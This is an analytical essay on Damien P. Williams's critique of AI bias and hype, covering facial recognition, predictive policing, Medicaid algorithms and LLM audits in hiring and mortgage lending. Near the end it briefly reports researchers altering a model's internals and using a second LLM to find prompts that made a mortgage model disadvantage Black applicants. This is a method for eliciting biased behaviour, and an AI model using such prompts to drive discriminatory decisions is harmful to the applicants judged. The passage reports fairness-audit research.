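# Damien P. Williams on AI bias, hype and TESCREAL ideologies

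## Who Damien P. Williams is and why he says technology carries values

Damien Patrick Williams is a philosopher who studies how human beliefs and values end up in technology, especially in systems that companies sell as artificial intelligence. He is an assistant professor of philosophy and data science at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. His Virginia Tech profile, *Damien Patrick Williams*, lists a bachelor's degree in philosophy (2005) and a master's in philosophy and religious studies (2008), both from Georgia State University. He then spent years as an adjunct lecturer and independent researcher. In 2016 several scholars, including the political theorist Langdon Winner, suggested that his questions belonged in science and technology studies (STS), the study of how societies shape science and technology and are shaped by them. He went to Virginia Tech, where he earned a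 second master's in 2018 and a doctorate in STS in 2022.

Williams did much of this work in public. He started the blog *A Future Worth Thinking About* in 2013, and he posts elsewhere as @Wolven or @wolvendamien. On the blog's "about" page, he argues that everyone should take part in thinking about new technology because it affects everyone. He worries about the "lag time" between when a society first encounters something strange and when it adjusts, because people do lasting harm in that period. One of his examples is the race science that arose to justify slavery. In an early post, he gives an early version of his later position, that people fear a prophecy about machine intelligence that they wrote themselves and can rewrite.

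### The dissertation

Williams says that when he began this work, designers and programmers were skeptical of or hostile to the idea that anyone's beliefs could affect data, code and mathematics. By 2022 almost everyone had heard of "algorithmic bias", so Williams (2022), in *Belief, Values, Bias, and Agency*, asked what discussions of it still left out. He asked which beliefs and values go into AI, how deeply they are embedded, and how the experience of marginalized people could change what engineers build.

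Williams argues that AI rests on a long history of prejudice and of religious and magical ideas, and that both persist because the people who build AI think of their work as objective. He blames the refusal to examine those foundations for both the prejudice in algorithmic systems and the hype that companies use to sell them. The hype makes it harder for the people subject to a system to find out what it does to them.

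Williams's dissertation draws on fields that are rarely combined in writing about computers. He takes the notion of myth from religious studies, where it means a story that carries a culture's values and shapes what its members try to make. He takes the question of whose life counts as fully human from disability studies and race and gender studies. He links eugenics to transhumanism, the project of enhancing people by technology, and transhumanism to the "supercrip", a stock figure admired for overcoming disability. He traces all three to white supremacist and colonial myths. In his closing chapter, he concludes that research and policy should begin with the experience of the people whom existing systems serve worst.

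That is a very broad historical claim, and a shared ancestry of ideas isn't enough to show that any particular program treats anyone badly. Showing that requires an explanation of how it happens, which Williams gives more plainly in two later chapters.

### From a designer's assumptions to a finished system

Williams's explanation of how technology comes to carry values starts with a broader meaning of "bias" than the usual one, prejudice. In *Disabling AI*, Williams (2024) uses the word for any tendency or expectation that comes with a point of view, so anyone who learns to anticipate a pattern has acquired a bias. He objects specifically to prejudicial bias, which serves a prejudice that nobody has examined.

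Waters and Honenberger (2025) also reject the idea that bias is always a defect. They define bias as the violation of a standard of symmetry, and argue that many biases in AI systems are benign. Under their definition, one can check for bias by naming the standard and looking for departures from it. Williams draws the line by whether people have questioned their own assumptions, which is harder to observe from outside. A team could also examine a prejudice at length and decide to keep it, which is an awkward case for his distinction.

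Williams argues roughly that the people who commission, design and operate a system hold expectations about gender, race and ability. So did the police officers, employers and photographers who came before them. Their decisions left records, which developers use to train new systems, so old judgments become data.

Values also enter through categories and goals. A new system usually inherits the purpose and assumptions of the method it replaces. A program that allocates welfare benefits, for example, depends on assumptions about what recipients need and what the payments are for. Williams makes the same point about web search. Google orders results using a searcher's location, language and device. Somebody chose those factors and their weights, so a ranking that looks neutral can rest on many such choices. The US standards agency NIST accepts much of this argument. It counts human, institutional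 and societal factors as significant sources of AI bias, and says efforts to fix the problem have focused on datasets and algorithms instead.

Finally, the finished system makes some actions easier than others. Williams (2026), in *On Bullshit Engines' Politics*, uses the term "affordances" for the design features that indicate and influence how people use a thing. A stool is easier to sit on than to travel on. A social media site may make reposting easier than writing something new. Users can work against a design and sometimes change what it does, but most will do what is easiest most of the time. Their behavior then supplies data for the next version.

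Williams's point about affordances extends his criticism beyond bad data. If he is right, developers could correct every record and still build a system that pushes people in a direction nobody has defended.

### Winner's theory and the low bridges of Long Island

Williams takes the core of this view from Winner, who helped steer him into STS. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) defined politics as arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within those arrangements. He argued that a physical thing can settle a political question, sometimes through a design choice that could have been different, such as the height of a bridge. He distinguished these cases from technologies he called inherently political, of which his clearest example was the atom bomb. He thought the bomb needs a rigid chain of command under any government.

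Williams treats AI, like the bridge, as a matter of choice, and insists that neither the technology nor its present forms are inevitable. Winner gives a reason to make such choices early: people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, and they lose it as money, equipment and habits build up around the original design.

Winner's most famous example concerns Robert Moses, who directed the building of roads, parks and bridges around New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. On Long Island, Moses laid out parkways with about two hundred low overpasses. A few left only nine feet of clearance at the curb, too little for a twelve-foot bus. Relying on Robert Caro's biography of Moses, *The Power Broker*, Winner concluded that Moses had chosen the height to keep buses off the parkways. This limited access to Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park, for poor and Black New Yorkers,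 who mostly traveled by public transit. Moses also vetoed a railroad extension to the beach. Williams tells much the same story but adds Puerto Rican New Yorkers to the people Moses wanted to exclude.

The story is less well supported than its fame suggests. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, traced Caro's evidence for the motive to two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, said that Moses had told him to build low. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, had measured a bridge with a yardstick and drawn his own conclusion, which he passed on to Caro almost half a century after the event. Joerges knew of no earlier source. He added that Black New Yorkers could reach the Long Island beaches by other routes, and that raising the bridges would have cost a great deal. The most damaging point is that American parkways generally barred trucks, buses and other commercial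 vehicles, so Moses was following the ordinary rule. Joerges still called Moses a "structural racist" whose policies left race and class relations as they were, but who never pursued an explicitly racist scheme.

The French sociologist Bruno Latour, in Domus' *Bruno Latour* (2022), granted that Moses discriminated against trucks, since the plans were explicit about it, but dismissed as ideology the charge that he also discriminated against Black bus passengers. His wider objection is that a design rarely reveals its designer's intention, because things come to be used in ways their makers didn't intend. The architects of Haussmann's Paris used back stairs to keep servants apart from the bourgeoisie, but didn't foresee that students would use them.

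Williams mentions similar objections from critics who point to other bus routes and critics who think Moses probably had no racist intention. He replies that people build their values into things "consciously or unconsciously", so the argument doesn't depend on a deliberate plan. Winner made the same point in 1980. He blamed long neglect more than active intention for the buildings, buses, sidewalks and plumbing that shut many disabled people out of public life. His other example was the mechanical tomato harvester, which cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton but was usable only by large farms. The number of California tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had been lost. As far as Winner knew, nobody had accused the machine's developers of planning this.

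This reply addresses the objection about intention but not the one about effect. If a rule already kept buses off the parkways, the low bridges kept out hardly anyone else at the time. At most, they made the exclusion hard to undo, since repealing a regulation costs a later government far less than raising two hundred overpasses.

Joerges's own history still supports the weaker claim that Williams needs. He describes the parkways as landscapes for the car-owning middle classes, built to a national code that parks officials broadly shared. The parkways therefore embodied values whether or not Moses held a grudge against Black bathers. But under the weaker claim, nobody can infer from the bridges what Moses thought, and someone has to find out separately for each design who couldn't get through and why. The inaccessible sidewalk is a much better example than the overpass.

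It is also unclear how far a bridge can serve as a model for software. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, the opening chapter of the book that contains Williams's essay, argue that philosophers have read Winner too narrowly, as a theory of single objects and their immediate effects. Social media algorithms fit that reading badly because they are constantly recalibrating. Williams partly addresses this point by stressing that artifacts belong to systems, as a dry-erase marker is of little use without a whiteboard, and that the things people use reshape their values in return. But constant change makes his claims harder to test. A surveyor can still measure an overpass decades later, whereas an audit of an algorithm may describe a version that its owner has since replaced.

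### What designers miss

Williams advises designers to use bracketing, a practice from qualitative research in which people identify their expectations and account for where those are likely to lead. A team that brackets asks which questions it hasn't asked and whose perspective it has left out. Williams attributes the harm to people being unable or unwilling to do this. He cites a group of AI health researchers who prompted their system to find molecules that harm people, were shocked when it succeeded, and said that they "are not trained to consider it".

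Bracketing is limited because nobody can list a perspective they don't know is missing. Here Williams draws on standpoint theory, the view that a person's social position affects what they can know. People a system works well for have little reason to notice its assumptions, but people it fails run into them repeatedly and so learn things about the system that its designers haven't needed to learn.

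His examples are wearable devices that monitor a user's walk and tone of voice. If developers train a gait monitor only on people without disabilities, it will misread the walk of someone with cerebral palsy or spina bifida. People in the United States often tell Black women that they sound angry when they are speaking neutrally. A device that learned "proper" tone from the everyday conversations of white male programmers might repeat that stereotype by advising a Black woman to calm down. Williams bases these predictions on the likely training data and reports no trial of such a device. They are plausible, and a developer could test them cheaply before release if someone on the team thought to do so.

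Whether anyone does ask depends partly on who takes part. In 2017 Williams sat in on eight weeks of workshops on technology and consciousness at the research organization SRI International. The 46 attendees included neuroscientists, philosophers, computer scientists and a Buddhist meditation instructor, but only twelve were women and six were people of color. One was hard of hearing and had no sign interpreter, and nobody used a wheelchair. The experts had no agreed definition of what they were trying to build and, according to Williams, had not considered the consequences of lacking one. These workshops alone can't show that a different group would have reached better conclusions. The disability movement that Winner described is stronger evidence, because in the 1970s disabled people pointed out countless barriers in ordinary machines and buildings, and designers began to rebuild them.

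Williams argues that marginalized people should be more than consulted. He wants them to have primacy of place within organizations, with real oversight and authority over the issues that most affect them. The argument about knowledge gives a good reason to ask people who know where a system fails, but giving them authority over it also requires a premise about justice, for instance that those harmed by a decision should have power over it. Williams plainly holds some such view. He also concedes that no single answer fits every case, and he leaves fairly open how an organization should decide when marginalized groups want different things.

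### Why he puts "AI" in scare quotes

Williams writes "AI" in quotation marks throughout, for conflicting reasons. In the dissertation he objects to the word "artificial" because he thinks it would force any mind that people created to start by defending the reality of its own experience. He preferred terms such as "autonomous created intelligence", coined by the futurist Jamais Cascio.

His other reason is that the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" mislead the public about what the systems can do. A privacy and technology center at Georgetown University gave the same reason in 2022 when it announced that it would stop using the terms. Williams adds that this vocabulary helps companies present a product as both extremely powerful and outside their control or responsibility. Critics can also repeat the exaggerated claims of a technology's makers, and the historian Lee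 Vinsel calls such criticism "criti-hype".

By 2026 Williams was calling "AI" "a moving cipher seeking a referent", a marketing term that refers to nothing concrete. That is too strong. People have no agreed definition of health either, yet doctors can tell whether a treatment works. Similarly, people can test what a given system can do, whatever its makers call it. The complaint about responsibility holds up better, because it applies even if the systems are very capable. The company that builds such a machine has still chosen the machine's data and goals, and the people it was tested on.

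## Automated decisions about Black and disabled people

Williams applies his argument most fully to facial recognition, which compares a photo of a face with a database of known faces. In *Fitting the Description* (Williams, 2020), he argues that American police have long treated Black people as suspects and that the software automates the habit. He traces US policing to the patrols that hunted people who had escaped slavery. He also cites psychologists who found that people see Black children as older and more imposing than white children of similar age and build. His title comes from the phrase officers use to justify stopping someone who supposedly resembles a suspect.

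Williams begins the technical part of his argument with cameras. Early photographers mostly had wealthier white customers, and they used strong contrast to keep those faces clear, which lost the detail in anything dark. From 1954 Kodak adjusted its film with the "Shirley card", a picture of a white woman. Williams thinks digital cameras inherited these choices. One of his examples is a Hewlett-Packard camera from 2009 that turned to follow white faces but not Black ones.

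Police arrest Black people disproportionately, so Black faces are overrepresented in mugshot databases. Williams says developers train most facial recognition systems on those databases, and that the software therefore works worst on the people police are most likely to use it on. He repeats this account in *Disabling AI*. Most of it is accurate, but the steps don't follow from one another quite as he says.

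### What the tests found

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately programs sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++ classified faces as male or female, using 1,270 photos of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. None of the programs misclassified more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. Williams cites the study to show that imaging systems work less well on Black women. But guessing someone's sex is a different task from finding a face in a database, and NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) lists confusion between the two among the faults of press coverage.

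*Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes how the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to search 25,000 arrest photos for every member of Congress. The test cost $12.33. The software matched 28 of the 535 members to somebody else's mugshot. People of color made up nearly 40 percent of the false matches but only 20 percent of Congress, so the software was about two and a half times as likely to mismatch them as their white colleagues.

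Suppe (2018) noted in *Amazon's facial recognition tool misidentified 28 members of Congress in ACLU test* that the ACLU had left the confidence threshold at its default of 80 percent. Amazon said police should use at least 95 percent. A stricter setting would have reduced errors, but police departments could use the default too.

NIST runs much larger tests. In its latest comparison by demographic group, it searched about 858,000 visa-style photos against a database of roughly 350,000 people born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia and East Asia. The results depended heavily on the algorithm. With one, no group's false match rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. With others, the rate was about 19 times as high for West African women and about 200 times as high for East Asian women. Part of the difference came from the number of people from each group in the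 database. After NIST adjusted for this, the false match rate for West African women was still about 4 times that of Eastern European women with one algorithm and about 60 times with another.

Among the worst algorithms, these gaps are not much smaller than in 2019, when NIST found that false positives often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. But a careful buyer can now choose an algorithm with a small gap. In 2019, some algorithms from China reversed the usual pattern for East Asian faces, which fits Williams's view that a system reflects where it was built and who built it. NIST's latest comparison has no direct figure for Black Americans because it used country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and chose countries with little recent migration from other continents, which ruled out the United States.

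NIST's work also corrects Williams's account of cameras. Underexposed photos of dark skin mostly cause misses, in which the software fails to connect two pictures of the same person. In a criminal investigation, a miss usually helps the person police are looking for. False matches, which put innocent people at risk, happen even with excellent portraits. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, one possible cause is training data with too few people from a group.

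That makes Williams's claim about mugshots puzzling. If developers trained their software mostly on mugshots, and Black people are overrepresented in mugshots, the software should be unusually good at telling Black faces apart. He seems to confuse the photos developers use for training with the photos police search.

His argument can still hold because of which photos are in the gallery that police search. NIST estimates the number of false matches by multiplying the number of searches for each group, the rate at which faces from each pair of groups falsely match, and the number of people from each group in the gallery. In its toy example, the gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Two different women falsely match once in 100,000 comparisons, and two different men once in 10 million. A search for a woman who isn't in the gallery then has about a 20 percent chance of a false match, compared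 with 0.8 percent for a man. A thousand searches for each would produce about 200 false matches for women and 8 for men.

Police control two of NIST's three terms, since they decide whom to search for and whose photos to keep. They could therefore produce unequal errors even with software that was equally accurate on every face. Snow gave no racial breakdown of the arrest photos, so this may explain some of the ACLU's result.

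### How patrols turn into data

Police practice can also distort a program's crime predictions. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 offenses a year, but police patrol District B twice as heavily as District A. Officers make arrests for 10 percent of offenses in A and 20 percent in B, or 100 and 200 arrests. A model that learns only from arrests will predict twice as much crime in B.

If police then assign patrols in proportion to the prediction, B will keep getting two-thirds of them. Next year's arrests will be 100 and 200 again, and the model will appear to have been right. If police instead send 80 percent of patrols to the district with the higher prediction, they will make 60 arrests in A and 240 in B. B will then have four times as many recorded arrests as A, up from twice as many, even though residents' behavior hasn't changed. Each person's first arrest also adds their photo to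 the mugshot gallery, which exposes more people in B to false matches.

Williams gives a historical example of this, drawing on Charlton McIlwain's book *Black Software*. In the 1960s and 1970s, IBM helped the US government build weighted ratings of criminality from paper records. Black neighborhoods tended to get high risk ratings, which brought more police, as did the presence of a "high risk" person in a "low risk" white neighborhood. Police departments then used the ratings to train officers and eventually software.

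The size of the distortion depends on how police learn about an offense. They find most drug possession by stopping and searching people, so arrests for it depend heavily on where they patrol. Victims report many burglaries wherever they live, so a model trained on those reports would be less sensitive to patrols. The example assumes that offense rates are equal across districts. Real rates may differ, but a police department can't determine that from arrest figures alone.

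Wrongful arrests show why the gallery matters. Capital B, a nonprofit newsroom, counted seven Black people whom police had wrongly arrested after facial recognition matches. This count can't give an error rate because it leaves out the number of searches and any wrongful arrests that never came to light. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Facial recognition software had matched a frame of gas station video to a mugshot that was in the gallery only because police had arrested her in 2015 over an expired driver's license. The victim then picked her out of a photo lineup, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

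Investigators have traditionally run such searches without a minimum similarity score, so the software always returns a fixed number of the most similar faces. If the person in the picture isn't in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, however accurate the software is, and a human has to rule them all out.

### Would better accuracy answer the objection?

Companies have a reasonable reply to criticism of facial recognition's accuracy. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in NIST's mugshot tests, including one with 12 million identities, and had reached the "top tier" for fairness in false positives. The industry had also argued that the remaining gaps are between very low error rates. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* gives an example in which the false match rate for Black women was ten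 times that for white men, but still only 0.1 percent.

A false match rate of one in a thousand is low when an airline compares one traveler with one passport photo, but at the same setting, a search of 25,000 photos from the same group would be expected to produce about 25 false matches. Operators can require a stricter match for searches, but they need to know which group's error rate to base it on. NIST recommends using the group with the most false positives.

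Williams would object to facial recognition for surveillance even if it worked perfectly. In *Any Sufficiently Advanced Neglect is Indistinguishable from Malice* (2019), he endorsed an argument by the researchers sarah aoun and Nasma Ahmed that greater accuracy would give police an excuse to use the technology more on communities of color. Following the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, he named it as something nobody should build. One of his examples is COINTELPRO, the FBI program that monitored Martin Luther King Jr. and the Black Panther Party. The FBI had no trouble recognizing King, so the wrong was the surveillance itself.

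So NIST's results, good or bad, can't settle the question for Williams. He needs to show that police will mostly misuse the technology and that rules can't restrain them. He reaches that conclusion too quickly in *Fitting the Description*, where he writes that these systems "specifically exist for the purposes of oppression and subjugation". When the ACLU published its test, Amazon told BuzzFeed News that Rekognition had helped to prevent human trafficking and reunite missing children with their families. Amazon was defending its own product, but a ban would give up real uses of this kind, and Williams doesn't weigh them.

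Williams has better grounds for doubting the rules. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, IBM left the facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling the technology to police. Within a week the ACLU revealed that Microsoft had tried to sell it to the Drug Enforcement Administration between 2017 and 2019. Those efforts support Williams's question about what each company counts as policing, though they came before the pledge and so don't show that Microsoft broke it.

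Williams found a similar problem in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles that the White House published in October 2022. On his blog, he counted 16 uses of the phrase "law enforcement", 14 of them about why its needs might override the Blueprint's recommendations. The same was true of 10 of the 11 uses of "national security". The White House also left military AI to the Defense Department's own principles. The exemptions covered the agencies whose surveillance worries him most, though counting phrases is a crude method, since a single broad exemption would do as much damage as twenty.

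They made little practical difference because the Blueprint never had legal force. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI built on it, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### Cyborgs whom designers left out

Police databases contain too many Black faces, while designers often forget disabled people. Williams reports that the vision systems of some automated vehicles failed to classify wheelchair users or people on crutches as pedestrians. In his 2019 talk, he said a self-driving car had a roughly 90 percent chance of hitting a wheelchair user who pushes backward. He described no trial behind that number, and it is hard to believe as a collision rate on real roads. The worry is still sound, because a developer who has only seen people wheel themselves forward may never test for anything else.

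In *Heavenly Bodies*, Williams (2019) finds this neglect especially strange because disabled people already live the way many technologists imagine people will live in the future. Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word "cyborg" in 1960 for a human who could survive in space because technology regulated their body chemistry. Kline had helped develop antidepressants, and Williams argues that the idea grew out of his work on mental illness. Both men worked at Rockland State Hospital in New York, which was repeatedly accused of abusing its patients. The disability scholar Alison Kafer thinks their research very likely depended on patients who hadn't consented.

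Popular culture later turned the cyborg into a superhuman, and scholars such as Donna Haraway made it a metaphor for how everyone is entangled with technology. Williams thinks both versions push aside people who actually depend on devices. He borrows the word "tryborg" from the writer Jillian Weise, who uses it for people who want the glamour of merging with machines without the infections, repairs and daily adjustments.

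Williams takes from the philosopher Ashley Shew the point that everyone would be disabled in space. People who already move by pushing off surfaces might adapt to weightlessness better than most astronauts, and people with diabetes already monitor their bodies as closely as a space traveler would have to. Yet engineers rarely let such people direct the work. Shew observes that many wheelchair users want to get into the same places as everyone else, not to use the exoskeletons that companies build for them.

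Williams goes too far when he says that "most if not all disabled people are cyborgs". Many disabled people use no implant, device or drug. He also objects when others apply the word to anyone with a smartphone, so he needs a reason to use it so broadly himself. But his practical point, that people who live with a device know how it fails, doesn't depend on calling them cyborgs.

### An algorithm that cut home care

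Leaving people out has more serious consequences when software decides how much help they get. In *Disabling AI*, Williams argues that benefits algorithms encode nondisabled people's ideas about the best place for a disabled person to live, including beliefs left over from the nineteenth century, when states forced many disabled people into institutions. He relies on a policy report from a 2020 symposium at Georgetown Law and does not examine any program in detail.

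A well-documented case from Arkansas, which Williams does not cite, allows a closer test. Until 2016, nurses used their own judgment to decide how many hours of home care a Medicaid recipient needed. The state then switched to an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment and gave each group a set number of hours. Colin Lecher reported for The Verge in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, though her condition had not improved. Litigation over the algorithm revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which lowered the hours of many people who had it.

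Several people sued with the help of Legal Aid of Arkansas. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that blocked the state from using the algorithm on them. In 2018 a county judge struck down the rule behind the algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice.

Much of this fits Williams's account. The people who lost care could not find out why, and only their lawsuit exposed an error that officials had missed. But the courts ruled on procedure and made no finding of prejudice against disabled people. The coding error looks like an ordinary mistake. The state also had a respectable reason for the change, since two nurses might give the same person different numbers of care hours and a formula would not.

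In his 2019 talk, Williams offers a way to judge such a case without proof of prejudice. He took the talk's title from the materials scientist Debbie Chachra and uses it to describe harms about which those in charge ignored repeated warnings. By that standard, the original error matters less than how the state responded to complaints, and Arkansas kept defending the system in court. Correcting the code would have restored some people's hours, but the state would still have had to justify how much care it assigned to each group.

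## Language models, prejudice and indifference to truth

The Arkansas formula followed written rules, so a lawsuit could expose the error in them. A large language model (LLM) learns to predict and generate language from very large amounts of text, picking up which words tend to go together rather than following written rules. In *Bias Optimizers* (2023), an essay for *American Scientist* magazine, Williams argues that this makes LLMs unusually good at absorbing and spreading prejudice.

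Williams opens by saying that if he took chatbots at face value, he would believe that men can sometimes be nurses but women can never be doctors, and that Black people are more likely to owe money than to be owed it. In his account, a model learns associations from text that prejudiced people wrote, then returns whatever best fits the prompt according to those associations. People then treat the answer as objective because a machine produced it. Williams calls the result a "confirmation bias optimizer".

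A model could exaggerate a prejudice as well as repeat it, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 80 percent of the sentences about doctors in the training text use "he". A model that picks words in proportion to their frequency will write "he" 80 percent of the time. A model that always picks the most likely word will write "he" every time, leaving out female doctors. If that model's output makes up half of the text about doctors in the next training set, the share of "he" will rise from 80 to 90 percent. Williams is referring to this kind of loop when he complains that developers' old, prejudiced text gets "scraped and re-scraped". Real chatbots usually choose words with some randomness, and developers adjust them after the first round of training, so the size of the effect has to be measured.

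### The Enron emails

Williams traces the problem to Word2Vec and GloVe, two programs from the 2010s that turned each word into a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways got similar lists. He blames the programs' prejudices on cheap training text such as the Enron emails, more than 600,000 messages by 158 employees of the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The emails include slurs against Muslims, ratings of women's pictures and sexual "jokes" about Black and Asian people.

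The papers that introduced the two programs give different sources from the one Williams names. For Word2Vec, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) describes training on about six billion words of Google News text. GloVe's developers at Stanford used Wikipedia, newswire and web pages. The mistake doesn't hurt Williams's argument much, and the correct history may even help it. He cites a 2017 paper in *Science* by Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan, who found human-like biases in word lists of this kind built from ordinary web text. If ordinary text is enough to produce these biases, developers can't solve the problem by leaving out one notorious archive.

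He also says that Word2Vec and GloVe made fewer associations as the amount of text grew, and that developers invented the transformer, the design behind GPT models, to solve this. This is close to the reverse of what happened. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), the second Word2Vec paper, reports that training on far more data than earlier published models used greatly improved the results, especially for rare words. The real limitation was that Word2Vec gave a word the same numbers in every context, so "bank" had the same numbers in a sentence about a river as in one about a loan. A transformer recalculates the numbers from the surrounding words.

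### Résumé screening

In his 2026 chapter, Williams writes that systems involving generative AI recommend white male job candidates "almost 100% of the time". He cites Wilson and Caliskan's *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), but they did not find this.

The researchers took 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations, and gave the résumés first names associated with Black or white men or women. Three language models ranked the résumés by similarity to each job description. For each model and occupation, the researchers tested whether one group was significantly overrepresented in the top 10 percent, which made 27 tests per comparison. White names did better in 85.1 percent of the race tests and Black names in 8.6 percent. Male names did better in 51.9 percent of the gender tests and female names in 11.1 percent.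 White male names did better than Black male names in all 27 tests, but they did better than white female names in only five and worse in seven.

So the figure near 100 percent describes how often Black men lost. The text of GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates in new test* (2024), which Williams also cites, is correct on this, but its headline suggests his reading.

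A count of significant tests also doesn't show how large the differences were. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reused the data, having one of the models pick 50 résumés from equal numbers of white and Black men. On average, the group that did worse was selected at 0.76 times the rate of the other, or roughly 22 places to 28. A common American rule of thumb treats any ratio below 0.8 as discriminatory, and about 55 percent of the rankings fell below it. Only 21 percent counted as discriminatory under a cutoff based on statistical significance. That would still be a serious disadvantage for real applicants, but it is far below "almost 100%".

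The direction of the result also depended on which names were used. In the main tests, the white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, to match the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names, Black names did better in 14 of the 27 tests and white names in six. The models may have been responding partly to how common a name was. An applicant with an uncommon name is disadvantaged either way, but if frequency is part of the cause, removing learned prejudice against Black people would not fully fix the problem.

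Williams overstates the evidence on disability too. He says résumé sorters have been rejecting any résumé that mentions disability, and cites a 2024 paper by Kate Glazko and colleagues. By Wilson and Caliskan's summary of that paper, ChatGPT ranked résumés that mentioned disability in connection with an award highest in only 25 percent of cases. This is a bad result, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT rejected every résumé that mentioned disability.

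His boldest claim in 2023 was that these problems "will only increase" as chatbots become more powerful. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) provide the best test so far in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* They showed 14 models about 24,000 pairs of applicants who were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name, and asked whether to call each applicant. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, recommended calling white applicants 2.1 percentage points more often. That gap is slightly larger than the 1.6 points that economists had found when they sent fictitious applications to 108 large American companies.

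Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favored men, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favored women.

The prediction looks wrong for this task, though one model is weak evidence about a whole generation, and the test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026. A screener that favors Black applicants by three points is also still judging people by race. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers reversed the gap through the adjustments they make after initial training. If so, the result supports Williams's more basic claim that a system's biases depend on its makers' choices.

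Other audits found less consistent patterns. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared the same résumés with and without names. One Gemini model gave an underqualified applicant a lower score with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name, while some other models gave named résumés higher scores. Removing names isn't a complete solution. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026), nine models used to score candidates could still detect cues to gender after the researchers had removed the explicit ones.

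These are all laboratory tests, and the makers of two of the models in the 2024 study told GeekWire they hadn't intended them for hiring. Evidence about commercial products may come from the courts. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

### Mortgage advice

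Williams's claim about mortgages is better supported. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), Bowen, Stein and colleagues took 1,000 real loan applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score to make 6,000. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. It recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and suggested interest rates about 0.35 percentage points higher. Among applicants with low credit scores, the approval gap was 13.3 points.

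For comparison, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* found a gap of 1 to 2 points in human lenders' denials after accounting for observable risk, and found that unobserved risk explained at least some of that gap. The methods differ, but a gap several times as large is fair support for Williams's claim that AI amplifies prejudice.

Williams leaves out that when the researchers told the model to "use no bias", the approval gap vanished and the gap in interest rates fell by about 60 percent. They had stated each applicant's race, which a lender would be unlikely to do, and they cautioned against applying their figures to current lending. But hiding race may not be enough, since in a revised version, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, they found gaps when the only clue to race was the applicant's name or city.

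More recent work suggests that a model can remain prejudiced internally even when its decisions look fair. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, each pair identical except that one applicant had a Black name and the other a white name. They found no racial gap in its approvals, but the model's internal calculations for the two sets differed, and the difference grew through most of its layers. By adding that difference back at a sensitive point, they could reverse nearly all decisions of certain types. They also used a second LLM to search for prompts, and it found some that made the model disadvantage Black applicants without an explicit request for bias.

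These results fit Williams's suspicion that companies cover up prejudice more than they remove it. They show that an audit of ordinary decisions can miss a weakness. But the researchers had to interfere with the model to get them, so the results don't show how often that weakness would harm anyone.

### Bullshit engines

Williams's other main charge is that LLMs are "bullshit engines". He takes the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished bullshit from lying. Liars have to care what the truth is, or at least what they think it is, because they want to lead others away from it. Bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true as long as it serves their purpose.

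Williams argues that an LLM can't lie because it has no concern for the facts. It produces the response that the user is statistically most likely to accept, and the same process produces both true and false responses. He therefore rejects the word "hallucination", which makes a false answer sound like a malfunction, and concludes that there is "no way to remove" fabrication from these systems. In one test, he asked Google's Bard for ten wild mushrooms to forage, with recipes. It described some toxic species as edible and supplied tasting notes.

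The label "bullshit" is awkward for a language model because Frankfurt's bullshitter is a person with something to gain, and a model may have no purposes. Williams partly concedes this by adding that AI systems care only insofar as they can care about anything. The label better fits a company that sells answers without much concern for whether they are true.

The bigger problem is the inference that error is unavoidable because the models are indifferent to truth. A pocket calculator doesn't care about arithmetic and produces all its answers by the same process, yet they are almost always right. Accuracy depends on how well the process tracks the truth, which engineers can improve without giving the machine any concern for truth.

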